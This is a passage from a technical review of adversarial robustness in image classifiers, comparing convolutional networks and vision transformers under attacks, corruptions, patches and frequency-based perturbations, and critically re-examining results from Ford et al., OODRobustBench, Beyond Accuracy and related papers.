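The loss on shifted images is surprising, because the same team found that robust networks rely more on shape and on coarse patterns, as people do. One possible reason is that a cue can survive an attack without being a reliable sign of the object. In the example above, the attacker reverses 100 faint differences but can lower a single difference of 0.5 only to 0.484. If the faint differences come from an animal's fur and the large one from the grass behind it, adversarial training makes the network rely more on the grass, a spurious cue that goes with the label in the training images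 but has no necessary connection to it. This could explain some of the loss, but ARES-Bench's accuracy scores don't measure how much.

### Robust networks and human judgement

Even a network that resists small changes may place the boundary between two classes differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this with the four networks in the leaderboard comparison above. For each pair of networks, the team searched an image generator's output for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". The search produced 1,008 pictures covering eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

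Each network agreed with people about half the time on the pictures designed to divide it from another network:

| Network | Agreement, pictures aimed at this network (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8 |
| Swin-L | 49.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6 |

The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. The four networks' scores have to average 50%, because two networks always give opposite answers to a picture and each human answer agrees with exactly one of them. It is more informative that no network stood out. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored at least 85.5%.

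Pictures aimed at other networks give a better estimate of general agreement. On these, the four networks matched people's choices between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with participants.

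When the team took confidence into account, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L matched people better than ViT-B and Swin-L on images made to fool other networks. This is weak evidence for a difference between convolution and attention, since the networks also differ in size and training, and the test used only one set of weights for each design. The test included no ordinarily trained networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training moved the four closer to human judgement or further from it.

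## Attacks and corruptions applied to the same image

Cameras add noise to every photograph, including those of objects an attacker has altered, so a deployed network can face a corruption and an attack in the same image. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that the two problems are closely related. They say that if a network makes even occasional mistakes under random noise, we should expect adversarial examples very close to the original image.

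### From noise errors to nearby adversarial examples

The argument starts with a flat decision boundary, which is the surface in the space of images where the predicted label changes. Take an image at distance d from the boundary and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every colour value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part is a single random number with standard deviation s. The network errs when this number exceeds d, so the error rate is m = Φ(−d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

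d = −s · Φ⁻¹(m)

With s = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(m) is −2.33 and the boundary is an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of s√n, where n is the number of colour values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that is 0.1 × √150,528, or 38.8, about 167 times the distance to the boundary. For the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, it is 5.5, about 24 times the distance.

The image's size affects the length of the noise but not the distance to the boundary. Random noise therefore has to be very large to cause an error even once in a hundred tries, whereas an attacker can cause the same error with a tiny change. If every colour value contributes equally to the direction to the boundary, an attacker can cover the distance of 0.23 by changing each value by about 0.15 of a grey level.

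Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against several of them, including Inception-v3 on ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the prediction, and its errors were further away than predicted.

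Single images can depart a lot from the flat-boundary formula. Under noise with standard deviation s = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula then gives a distance of 0.25 to the poodle boundary, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.19. But an attack that could choose any wrong label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary were flat, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri" at that distance. Either the network labelled far more of the copies "indri" than "miniature poodle", or the boundary curves sharply at that point.

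The formula is also less useful in reverse, because a low error rate under noise doesn't guarantee that the nearest error is far away. A thin region of errors next to the image fills almost none of the space that random noise reaches.

### Does robustness to corruption predict robustness to attack?

Training on noise should help against attacks if the two kinds of error are related, and Ford and colleagues found that it helps moderately. They trained an Inception-v3 on ImageNet for 130 epochs, adding Gaussian noise to each image with a standard deviation drawn between 0 and 0.4. The table gives its accuracy on some ImageNet-C corruptions, averaged over the five severities. They computed the corruptions in memory rather than using the stored files.

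| Corruption | Ordinary Inception-v3 (%) | Noise-trained Inception-v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| JPEG compression | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 |

Noise training made the network less accurate on fog and low contrast. Adversarial training had the same effect on CIFAR-10, where it reduced accuracy at the most severe contrast setting from 85.7% to 55.3%. The formula describes Gaussian noise, which changes each colour value independently. Fog and low contrast change large areas together, so there is no reason to expect the formula to apply to them.

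Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared robustness to corruptions with robustness to attacks across 326 ImageNet backbones. Their corruption score is a network's accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by its clean accuracy. Their attack score combines accuracy under FGSM and ten-step PGD, both at 8/255, and is also divided by clean accuracy. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.01. Between the attack score and a score for drawings, silhouettes and other changes of style, it was −0.08. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

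The near-zero correlation is inconclusive because some of the scores behind it look wrong. The table shows a selection of the scores as percentages of clean accuracy. All the networks were trained only on ImageNet-1K. The paper's results table doesn't list input sizes.

| Network and training | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack score (%) | Corruption score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
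| ResNet-50, ordinary | 26 | 76 | 3 | 51 |
| ResNet-50, A1 recipe | 26 | 80 | 55 | 5 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 26 | 64 | 36 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ordinary | 27 | 77 | 16 | 56 |
| ConvNeXt-T, ordinary | 29 | 83 | 9 | 65 |
| ConvNeXt-T, adversarial | 29 | 73 | 51 | 60 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ordinary | 89 | 84 | 12 | 70 |
| ConvNeXt-B, adversarial | 89 | 76 | 57 | 64 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 22 | 80 | 22 | 71 |
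| ViT-S/16, adversarial | 23 | 73 | 49 | 63 |
| ViT-B/16, ordinary | 87 | 81 | 18 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial | 87 | 77 | 55 | 69 |

A1 is a modern training recipe that runs for 600 epochs and uses no adversarial examples. According to these scores, it makes ResNet-50 harder to attack than adversarial training does, but leaves it with almost no accuracy on corrupted images. Neither result is believable. When Hesse and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a stronger attack, the average attack score of 19 networks trained with A1 fell from 47% to 5%. They seem to have used half the original budget, 4/255, since their score for the adversarially trained ViT-S matches Singh and colleagues' result at that budget. Masked gradients therefore probably inflated the original score.

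The corruption scores have a different problem. In Wang and colleagues' survey, a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe had 80.1% clean accuracy and an mCE of 68.0%, which corresponds to about 46% accuracy on corrupted images, or a corruption score near 58%. Hesse and colleagues' table also gives a corruption score of 2% for an ordinarily trained RegNet, another convolutional design, while the next smaller and next larger RegNets score 55% and 57%. I suspect the test's corrupted images were prepared incorrectly for some of the networks.

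Of the 326 networks, 57 were trained with A1 or one of its two shorter variants. Their high attack scores and very low corruption scores pull the correlation down. All 57 are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Hesse and colleagues found a negative correlation only in this group, and a positive one for transformers. When they repeated the analysis on networks similar to those in ARES-Bench, the correlation was 0.65. It is 0.71 among the six ordinarily trained networks in the table above, although six networks are too few to prove anything.

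The A1 networks probably also inflate the 0.80 correlation between the corruption score and the style-change score, because they do badly on both. Taori and colleagues found a much weaker correlation, 0.24, but they compared gains on corrupted images with gains on new photographs, not drawings.

Comparing each network with its adversarially trained counterpart avoids most of these problems. Across 11 pairs, the average attack score rose from 12% to 52% with adversarial training, while the corruption score fell from 66% to 62%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adversarial training appears to help with some corruptions and hurt with others, as it did in Ford and colleagues' tests, with the effects roughly canceling in the average.

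A network trained to resist corruptions can still have almost no resistance to adversarial attack. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested two CIFAR-10 networks that other teams had trained to resist corruptions. One was 83.5% accurate on corrupted and newly collected images and the other 80.4%, both higher than any adversarially trained network in the same table. Under attack on ordinary test images, their accuracy was 1.0% and 0.2%.

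Hesse and colleagues matched 46 convolutional networks with 46 transformers of nearly the same size. Both groups averaged 81% accuracy on clean images. The transformers scored higher on corruptions (69% against 62%) and attacks (20% against 11%), but only the difference on corruptions was statistically significant. The AutoAttack comparison lists the same 20% and 11%. This looks like a copying error, because AutoAttack lowered the scores of most ordinarily trained networks much further.

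### Corrupting before or after the attack

A test that combines a corruption with an attack has to specify which comes first. Let c be a corruption drawn at random, such as one sample of noise, and let 1{...} equal 1 when the label is correct and 0 when it is wrong. If the corruption comes first, the attacker sees the corrupted image before choosing the perturbation δ, and robust accuracy is

E over x, y and c of [ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1{f(c(x) + δ) = y} ]

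If the attack comes first, the attacker has to choose δ without knowing which noise will follow:

E over x and y of [ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ( E over c of 1{f(c(x + δ)) = y} ) ]

The average over the noise is now inside the minimum. A perturbation may cause a misclassification with one noise sample and not with the next, so the attacker judges it by the share of samples on which it works.

Suppose an image can receive one of two equally likely noise samples, and the attacker has two perturbations to choose from.

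| | Noise sample 1 | Noise sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation P | Wrong label | Correct label |
| Perturbation Q | Correct label | Wrong label |

An attacker who sees the noise picks P for sample 1 and Q for sample 2 and always wins, so robust accuracy is 0%. An attacker who has to choose in advance wins half the time with either perturbation, so robust accuracy is 50%. When noise is added to the image, knowing the sample can never hurt the attacker. Robust accuracy is therefore the same or lower when the image is corrupted first than when it is attacked first, apart from small effects where pixel values hit 0 or 1.

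When the attack is applied before the noise, PGD has to follow a gradient averaged over several noise samples. At each step, the program draws the samples, computes the loss gradient for each noisy version of the altered image, and averages the gradients. The tester then scores the finished perturbation on new noise samples. Using 20 samples per step requires 20 times as many gradient computations as using one. But if the tester uses only one, the perturbation may work only with that sample, and the network will look more robust than it is.

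The order matters differently for blur. If a perturbation alternates between +ε and −ε from one pixel to the next, a blur with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 turns each value into ε × (−1/4 + 1/2 − 1/4) = 0, or the same with the signs reversed. Blurring after the attack therefore removes this perturbation completely, while blurring before the attack leaves it intact. An attacker who expects the blur can choose a broad pattern instead, because a region where every value rises by ε still rises by ε after blurring.

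In practice, an attack can come before or after the corruption. For example, an attacker can put a sticker on a road sign before the camera adds noise, or alter the stored photograph afterwards.

Several published defences corrupt the image after the attack, for example with JPEG compression, fewer grey levels, or random resizing and padding. Ford and colleagues note that later work showed these defences do not improve adversarial robustness, and they found no improvement under Gaussian noise either. They suggest testing any new defence on noisy images as an easy check, since a method that only masks gradients would probably not improve robustness to noise.

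When noise is added to an image before the attack, theory limits how far the noisy image can be from an error. If a classifier gets a fraction m of an image's noisy copies wrong, and m is below 50%, then at least half of all the copies lie within −s · Φ⁻¹(m) of an error, whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary. With s = 0.1 and m = 1%, that distance is again 0.23. Ford and colleagues found their networks close to this limit, so making noisy images much harder to attack requires nearly eliminating errors under noise, which is difficult. One CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

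### OODRobustBench

In OODRobustBench, Li and colleagues tested 706 networks on images that were corrupted or shifted before being attacked. Most of the networks were trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and 187 were published by other teams. The ImageNet tests used four natural shifts (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet) and the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities. They attacked each network with the kind of attack used in its training.

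In the paper's October 2023 version, robust accuracy on ImageNet falls by an average of 27 points under distribution shift. Part of such a loss comes from the network misclassifying more images before any attack, and the attack may also succeed more often on the images it still classifies correctly. The paper's CIFAR-10 results can be used to separate these effects because they give accuracy on original and shifted images, both with and without an attack.

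| CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered images (%) | Shifted only (%) | Attacked only (%) | Shifted and attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, a wide ResNet, ranked 1st | 93.3 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 44.5 |
| Network ranked 111th | 83.3 | 65.0 | 43.3 | 25.4 |

The shift lowers the wide ResNet's robust accuracy by 26.3 points. On unshifted images, 75.9% of its correct answers survive the attack. If the same share survived on shifted images, its robust accuracy there would be 0.759 × 76.0, or 57.7%. Lower accuracy without the attack therefore accounts for about 13 of the 26 points, and the attack's higher success rate on shifted images accounts for the rest.

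A shift and an attack interact when their joint effect differs from what their separate effects predict, but the prediction depends on whether you add the accuracy points lost to each or multiply the shares of accuracy that remain. For the wide ResNet, adding the losses predicts 53.6% accuracy and multiplying the shares predicts 57.7%. Its actual accuracy, 44.5%, is lower than both. For the network ranked 111th, addition predicts 25.0%, almost exactly the actual result, while multiplication predicts 33.8%, so this network shows an interaction only on the multiplicative scale.

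The choice of scale also affects the paper's conclusion that recent progress brings diminishing returns. Li and colleagues base this on their finding that networks with higher robust accuracy lose more of it when images shift. The wide ResNet loses 26 percentage points and the network ranked 111th loses 18, but the wide ResNet keeps a larger share of its robust accuracy (63% versus 59%).

Robust accuracy on ordinary test images predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones well. For CIFAR-10, the fitted lines are

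natural shifts = 0.64 × robust accuracy − 6.3

corruptions = 0.79 × robust accuracy − 4.2

with all figures in percent. A network that scores 60% under attack on the usual images should score about 32% on attacked natural shifts and 43% on attacked corruptions. By extending a line of this kind for ImageNet, Li and colleagues predict that current training methods can reach at most 43% on shifted images.

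The 43% ceiling is a rough extrapolation. The networks that depart from the trend are mostly strong ones, which matter most for predicting a ceiling. ImageNet-A could also lower both the average and the ceiling. It makes up an eighth of the overall ImageNet score, and networks that are no more accurate on clean images than an ordinary ResNet-50 get close to chance accuracy on it even without an attack. Many adversarially trained networks are in that range.

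A few networks lose far more robust accuracy than others when images are noisy, so a high leaderboard rank for attacks on clean images doesn't guarantee robustness on noisy ones. One CIFAR-10 network, ranked 22nd on clean images, lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and fell to 57th place overall. Networks trained with AutoAugment, a set of strong automatic image edits, had a milder version of the same problem.

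OODRobustBench also changes the attack while keeping the images the same. Its six substitute attacks include one with a larger budget, one that measures the budget differently, and others that change colours or move pixels slightly. Robust accuracy on ImageNet falls by an average of 22 points. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under the training attack predicts results for other pixel budgets almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), but predicts results for other types of attack much less well (R² = 0.62).

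Li and colleagues find that newer architectures, extra data, augmentation and some kinds of regularisation can all improve robustness under distribution shift. The averages above mix many designs and training methods, so they can't show whether a ConvNeXt or a ViT of the same size keeps more of its robust accuracy.

### Adversarial patches in noisy pictures

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) combined adversarial patches with noise. They tested ten networks on 5,000 images from ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, using ready-made patches and noise of severity 2. The table shows five of the ten networks. Swin-T is the transformer closest in size to ResNet-50. The parameter counts come from other sources.

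| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | Patch (%) | Patch and Gaussian noise (%) | Patch and impulse noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 76.08 | 29.78 | 3.40 | 1.64 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.8 | 76.46 | 47.39 | 15.06 | 8.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 82.70 | 60.85 | 19.65 | 12.49 |
| Swin-T | 28.3 | 85.74 | 83.71 | 66.99 | 66.09 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 85.10 | 82.68 | 68.23 | 62.84 |

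Adding Gaussian noise to patched images lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 41 points and ViT-B/16's by 14. Kumar and Agarwal conclude that patches and noise interact, and that the interaction exposes a weakness of convolutional networks. But ResNet-50 would lose accuracy under this noise even without a patch. Their tables of accuracy and attack success omit results for noise alone, so readers can't tell whether the two interact or lower accuracy independently.

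The next table gives the noise-only accuracy at which each network would show no interaction between the patch and the noise. The first value comes from adding the accuracy losses in percentage points, and the second from multiplying the fractions of accuracy that remain. A noise-only accuracy above these values would mean that the patch and the noise do more damage together than their separate effects predict.

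| Network | No interaction, adding losses (%) | No interaction, multiplying shares (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 44.1 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| Swin-T | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.7 | 70.2 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich's results allow a rough estimate for ResNet-50, whose accuracy under Gaussian noise averaged about 29% over five severities on all 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 would probably score higher than that with noise alone in Kumar and Agarwal's test, because severity 2 is milder than the middle level and clean accuracy is higher on their 100 classes. A score above 29% would mean an interaction on the multiplied scale. It is much harder to guess whether the score would be above 41.5%.

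The attack success rates are better evidence, and they suggest that noise makes the patches work better on all four networks. Adding Gaussian noise raised the rate from 7.0% to 27.7% for ResNet-50, from 10.9% to 31.7% for GoogLeNet, from 0.7% to 8.9% for Swin-T and from 0.7% to 4.1% for ViT-B/16. Without noise, the patches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 22 points but had a success rate of only 7.0%, so success must count only certain errors, presumably those with the label each patch was designed to produce. Noise alone would seldom produce that label.

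The two transformers' lead is harder to interpret because another team had optimised the patches against AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, all convolutional networks. For every other network this is a transfer attack, and attacks computed on convolutional networks often transfer poorly to ViT. The patches barely affected either transformer, even without noise. A patch that Croce and Hein optimised against an ordinarily trained DeiT-S reduced that model's accuracy to 0.0%. ViT-B/16's 82.68% accuracy without noise therefore shows that these particular patches work poorly against it, and its 68.23% with Gaussian noise may mostly reflect how well it handles the noise.

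A fairer test would also optimise patches against ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, averaging over noise samples during optimisation. Size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Swin-T is about as large as ResNet-50 but more than three times as accurate under patches and Gaussian noise. The tables don't identify the weights, so differences in training might explain the whole gap. The test also omits ConvNeXt, the obvious network for checking whether attention is responsible.

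It is also unclear whether the noise or the patch was applied first. Kumar and Agarwal describe building their dataset by adding noise to patched images, but their discussion of attack success refers to applying patches to noisy images. A patch applied after the noise stays clean and might work better.

### Stacked corruptions and moved perturbations

Two corruptions can also combine badly without an attacker. Ford and colleagues found this by accident when they tested their noise-trained Inception-v3 on the stored ImageNet-C files, which have light JPEG compression on top of the noise.

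| Inception-v3 | Gaussian noise (%) | Gaussian noise, then light compression (%) | Loss from compression (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.3 | 36.6 | 3.7 |
| Noise training | 67.5 | 40.3 | 27.2 |

Compression shrank the benefit of noise training from 27.2 points to 3.7. At the highest noise level, it cut the noise-trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%, although a person can hardly see the difference between the images. The same network scored 63.6% on ImageNet-C's JPEG corruption, which compresses heavily but adds no noise, and there it beat the ordinary network. It could handle noise and compression separately but not compressed noise, probably because compression alters the fine structure of the noise it had learned to ignore.

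This makes it hard to predict performance in use from a table of single corruptions. A picture taken at night on a phone may have motion blur, noise and compression, in that order, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The 15 ImageNet-C corruptions form 210 ordered pairs, or 5,250 if each corruption can have any of five severities.

An image can also be shifted, rather than corrupted, after an attack. If a filter covers four pixels in a row with weights +1, −1, +1, −1, a perturbation of +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε changes its output by 4ε. If the pattern repeats along the row and the image moves by one pixel, the filter covers −ε, +ε, −ε, +ε and the change becomes −4ε. A filter that moves one pixel at a time would produce both values with or without the shift, but at different positions. The first-layer filters move four pixels at a time in ConvNeXt, 16 in ViT and two in ResNet-50, so in all three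 a one-pixel shift can reverse the effect of such a fine pattern on that layer's output.

An attacker can prepare for shifts, as for noise, by averaging the gradient over many of them. This averaging favours broad patterns over fine ones. Patches need less preparation because they keep working when moved or rotated, according to earlier research cited by Kumar and Agarwal. Neither OODRobustBench nor the patch-and-noise test shifts the attacked image, so we can't tell from them whether ViT's coarser steps make a perturbation more fragile than ConvNeXt's do.

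## Which design features and learned cues explain the differences

The most common explanation for the differences between the families is that convolutional networks rely on fine detail and transformers on coarse structure. Attacks differ in the same way, so blurring removes one made of fine alternating pixels but leaves one made of broad patches. Researchers also attribute the differences to the evidence a network learns to use, such as texture or background, or to parts of its design, such as the stem. Support for these explanations varies, because some researchers changed one part of a network and measured the effect, while others only observed that two properties occur together.

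### Coarse and fine patterns

Take a row of eight brightness values:

5, 3, 5, 3, 9, 7, 9, 7

A row of pixels with values 5, 3, 5, 3, 9, 7, 9, 7 is the sum of a coarse pattern, 4, 4, 4, 4, 8, 8, 8, 8, and a fine one, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1. The Fourier transform splits a whole image into many waves, each with a frequency (its number of cycles across the image), a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its light and dark bands). A low-pass filter keeps the coarse, low-frequency waves, and a high-pass filter keeps the fine, high-frequency ones.

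Networks can classify images fairly accurately from either low-frequency or high-frequency patterns alone. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet networks on severely filtered images. Accuracy was above 30% on low-pass images that looked like globs of colour, and reached 50% on high-pass images whose patterns people can barely see. Two networks with the same clean accuracy could therefore rely on different frequencies.

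A Fourier sensitivity map shows which frequencies disturb a network:

1. Choose one frequency and direction, and make a picture of that single wave.
2. Scale the wave to a fixed size and add it to every test image, with a random sign for each colour channel.
3. Record the network's error rate at that frequency's position on the map.
4. Repeat for the other frequencies, with the lowest at the centre.

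Yin and colleagues added single-frequency waves to ImageNet images, each with an ℓ2 norm of 15.7, which typically changes a pixel in a 224 × 224 image by about 18 grey levels. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training the same architecture on Gaussian noise made it much more robust to high frequencies and slightly less robust to the lowest ones. Training with AutoAugment gave the largest region of robustness around the lowest frequencies. Since the architecture stayed the same, these differences came from training.

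The maps help explain why noise training made Ford and colleagues' Inception-v3 worse on fog and low contrast. Those corruptions change mostly low frequencies, while noise has much more high-frequency content than a natural image. Yin and colleagues also put a low-pass filter in front of a CIFAR-10 network, which improved accuracy on noise and blur but lowered it on fog and contrast, as the frequency explanation predicts.

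The same paper contains a counterexample, a CIFAR-10 network trained on "fog noise", which is random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate on fog itself. Its accuracy was 90.9% at the lowest fog severity, compared with 96.1% for ordinary training, and 46.3% at the highest, compared with 74.3%. The strength of each frequency evidently doesn't determine how a corruption affects a network. Fog also lowers contrast and forms connected shapes, effects that independent random waves don't reproduce.

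### Does attention smooth and convolution sharpen?

Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average of tokens, using only positive weights. If each token in the row 5, 3, 5, 3, 9, 7, 9, 7 gives equal weight to the four tokens in its half of the row, the result is 4, 4, 4, 4, 8, 8, 8, 8. The fine pattern within each half disappears, but the edge between the halves remains.

A convolution filter can have negative weights, such as −1, 2, −1. These weights change the second and third values of the same row from 3 and 5 to −5 + 6 − 5 = −4 and −3 + 10 − 3 = 4. This makes the fine pattern four times as strong and removes the coarse level. But a filter with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 blurs, so whether a convolution sharpens depends on the weights it learns.

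In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) measured how the layers of trained networks change the high frequencies in feature maps. They trained with the DeiT recipe for 300 epochs, mainly using ResNet-50 and ViT-Ti, a very small ViT with about 6 million parameters. ResNet's layers tended to strengthen high frequencies. ViT's attention layers weakened them, except for the early ones, which strengthened them. The small two-layer networks between ViT's attention layers also strengthened high frequencies.

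*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues for the claim theoretically: an attention block can act only as a low-pass filter, and shortcuts and the two-layer networks merely slow the loss of fine detail as blocks accumulate. This argument applies to deep stacks; a single attention layer can still create a fine pattern by copying tokens to new positions, for example by turning 4, 4, 8, 8 into 4, 8, 4, 8. This may be why Park and Kim found the early exception.

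If each network relies on the frequencies its layers preserve, noise at those frequencies should harm it most. When Park and Kim added random noise to test images in one narrow frequency band at a time, high-frequency noise harmed ResNet more and low-frequency noise harmed ViT more. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) used a low-pass filter to remove high-frequency texture and likewise found that convolutional networks depend on it more than ViTs do.

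These tests change the image but not the network, so they show a difference in sensitivity but don't prove that attention causes it. Networks that use attention can evidently still make good use of fine detail. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), ViT-B beat ResNet on low-pass images, and three other transformers, Swin-B, ConViT-B and Twins-SVT-L, did about as well as ViT-B. On high-pass images, which keep fine detail, those three beat ViT-B. The paper attributes their advantage to the feature maps at several scales in Swin and Twins and to the convolution-like operation in ConViT.

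ResNet-50's final 7×7 grid is too coarse to represent the finest patterns. *Beyond Compression* (2026) therefore examines whether frequency information becomes harder to recover from deeper layers than the reduction in dimensions alone would predict. The earlier claims about smoothing should be checked against the same baseline.

In some experiments, Park and Kim replaced some of ResNet-50's convolution blocks with attention blocks, starting from the ends of its stages. The hybrid beat ordinary convolutional networks and ViTs on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They also compared its accuracy on corrupted images. Clean accuracy depended on where the attention blocks were placed. One at the end of the second stage raised it, while two or more in the third stage lowered it.

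They also limited how far a ViT's attention could reach. Attention over 5 by 5 neighbourhoods gave lower error on CIFAR-100 than attention over the full 8 by 8 grid, so a long reach doesn't explain attention's benefits there. Narrowing it further to 3 by 3 barely changed error on clean images but made the network clearly less robust to corruptions.

Park and Kim prefer a different explanation, that attention averages out variation between feature positions and flattens the loss, so small changes to the weights raise it less. ViT's loss was flatter than ResNet's, but the two networks differ in much more than attention, so the link between flatness and robustness is still a correlation.

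### Phase changes and low-frequency attacks

Ordinary pixel attacks tend to add fine patterns, which could make convolutional networks look worse than transformers. To test this, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built an attack that can change an image's waves directly. If M and φ are the magnitudes and phases of an image's waves, the altered image is

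X′ = F⁻¹[ M · a · exp(i(φ + b)) ] + c

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, *a* multiplies the magnitudes, *b* shifts the phases and *c* changes the pixels. The attack searches for changes that raise the network's loss while keeping the altered image, X′, close to the original. In most tests, the team allowed only one of the three kinds of change.

The pixel attack was the most effective against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and the phase attack was the most effective against ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and Swin-B. At strengths where the attacks usually succeeded, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but less robust to phase and magnitude changes. The phase attack mostly distorted high frequencies when the target was ResNet-50 and low frequencies when it was a transformer. When Kim and colleagues restricted the phase attack to high frequencies, it became more effective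 against ResNet-50 and much less effective against ViT-B.

This pattern doesn't hold for very small changes. When image quality was above about 45 to 50 decibels, meaning pixels typically changed by roughly one grey level, the ViTs were about as robust as the ResNets to phase and magnitude attacks.

DeiT-S was a different kind of exception, because the pixel attack worked best on it, as it did on the ResNets. This version of DeiT-S had been trained partly to imitate a convolutional network. When Kim and colleagues tested a DeiT-S trained without this imitation, the phase attack worked best. Which attack works best on a network therefore seems to depend on its training as well as its architecture.

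The transformers in the main comparison were also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while the ResNets were not, so the results could reflect data as well as architecture. Kim and colleagues report similar trends among networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, so data probably doesn't explain the whole difference. They didn't test ConvNeXt, so it is unknown whether a convolutional network with transformer-like design choices has the ResNet weakness, the ViT weakness or both.

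Later work supports the role of coarse patterns in attacks on transformers. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered adversarial CIFAR-10 images before giving them to ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B. The low and middle frequencies alone were enough to lower accuracy. But CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so their middle frequencies are coarse by ImageNet standards.

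Adversarial training also changes which frequencies matter. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an ordinarily trained network contain mostly high frequencies, while attacks on an adversarially trained one contain more low frequencies. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that in CLIP networks fine-tuned for robustness, the filters in the first layer had shifted towards low frequencies, and the first attention block had developed patterns that hardly depended on the image. Some of the smoothing in these networks therefore happens in the stem, before any attention. The finding doesn't by itself show how much robustness each change provides.

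### Texture and shape

An image holds much of an object's texture in fine detail and much of its shape in coarse structure. A popular explanation is that attention connects distant parts of an image, so transformers learn shape and keep working when noise damages texture. In their 2026 review, Mondal and Jagtap use this to explain why a ViT scored 28.1% on ImageNet-A in one study when a comparable BiT scored 6.5%.

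Researchers test the explanation with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Pinto and colleagues measured how often several networks classified these images by shape. They also tested how the networks used backgrounds and easy cues. Every network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and used its own standard training recipe. The results table doesn't list input sizes.

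| Network | Parameters (millions) | Cue-conflict accuracy (%) | Background gap (points) | Accuracy with random digits (%) | Accuracy with random objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-50 | 25 | 31.09 | 7.00 | 48.4 | 100.0 |
| BiT-152, four times as wide | 936 | 37.19 | 5.83 | 48.2 | 100.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 30.63 | 3.53 | 48.3 | 99.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 35.16 | 3.56 | 48.2 | 99.9 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 | 36.95 | 2.93 | 48.8 | 99.7 |
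| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 30.78 | 4.34 | 48.6 | 99.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 47.19 | 4.00 | 52.8 | 95.7 |
| Swin-B | 87 | 26.95 | 4.47 | 48.8 | 99.6 |
| Swin-L | 195 | 30.08 | 4.52 | 48.7 | 99.7 |

Neither attention nor size alone produces a preference for shape on cue-conflict images. ViT-L/16 is far ahead at 47.19%, but ViT-B/16 has the same kind of attention and is practically tied with ConvNeXt-B. Swin-B also uses attention and has the lowest score. BiT-50, a much smaller ResNet, scores slightly higher than both ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, and ConvNeXt-XL scores ten points lower than ViT-L/16 despite being larger.

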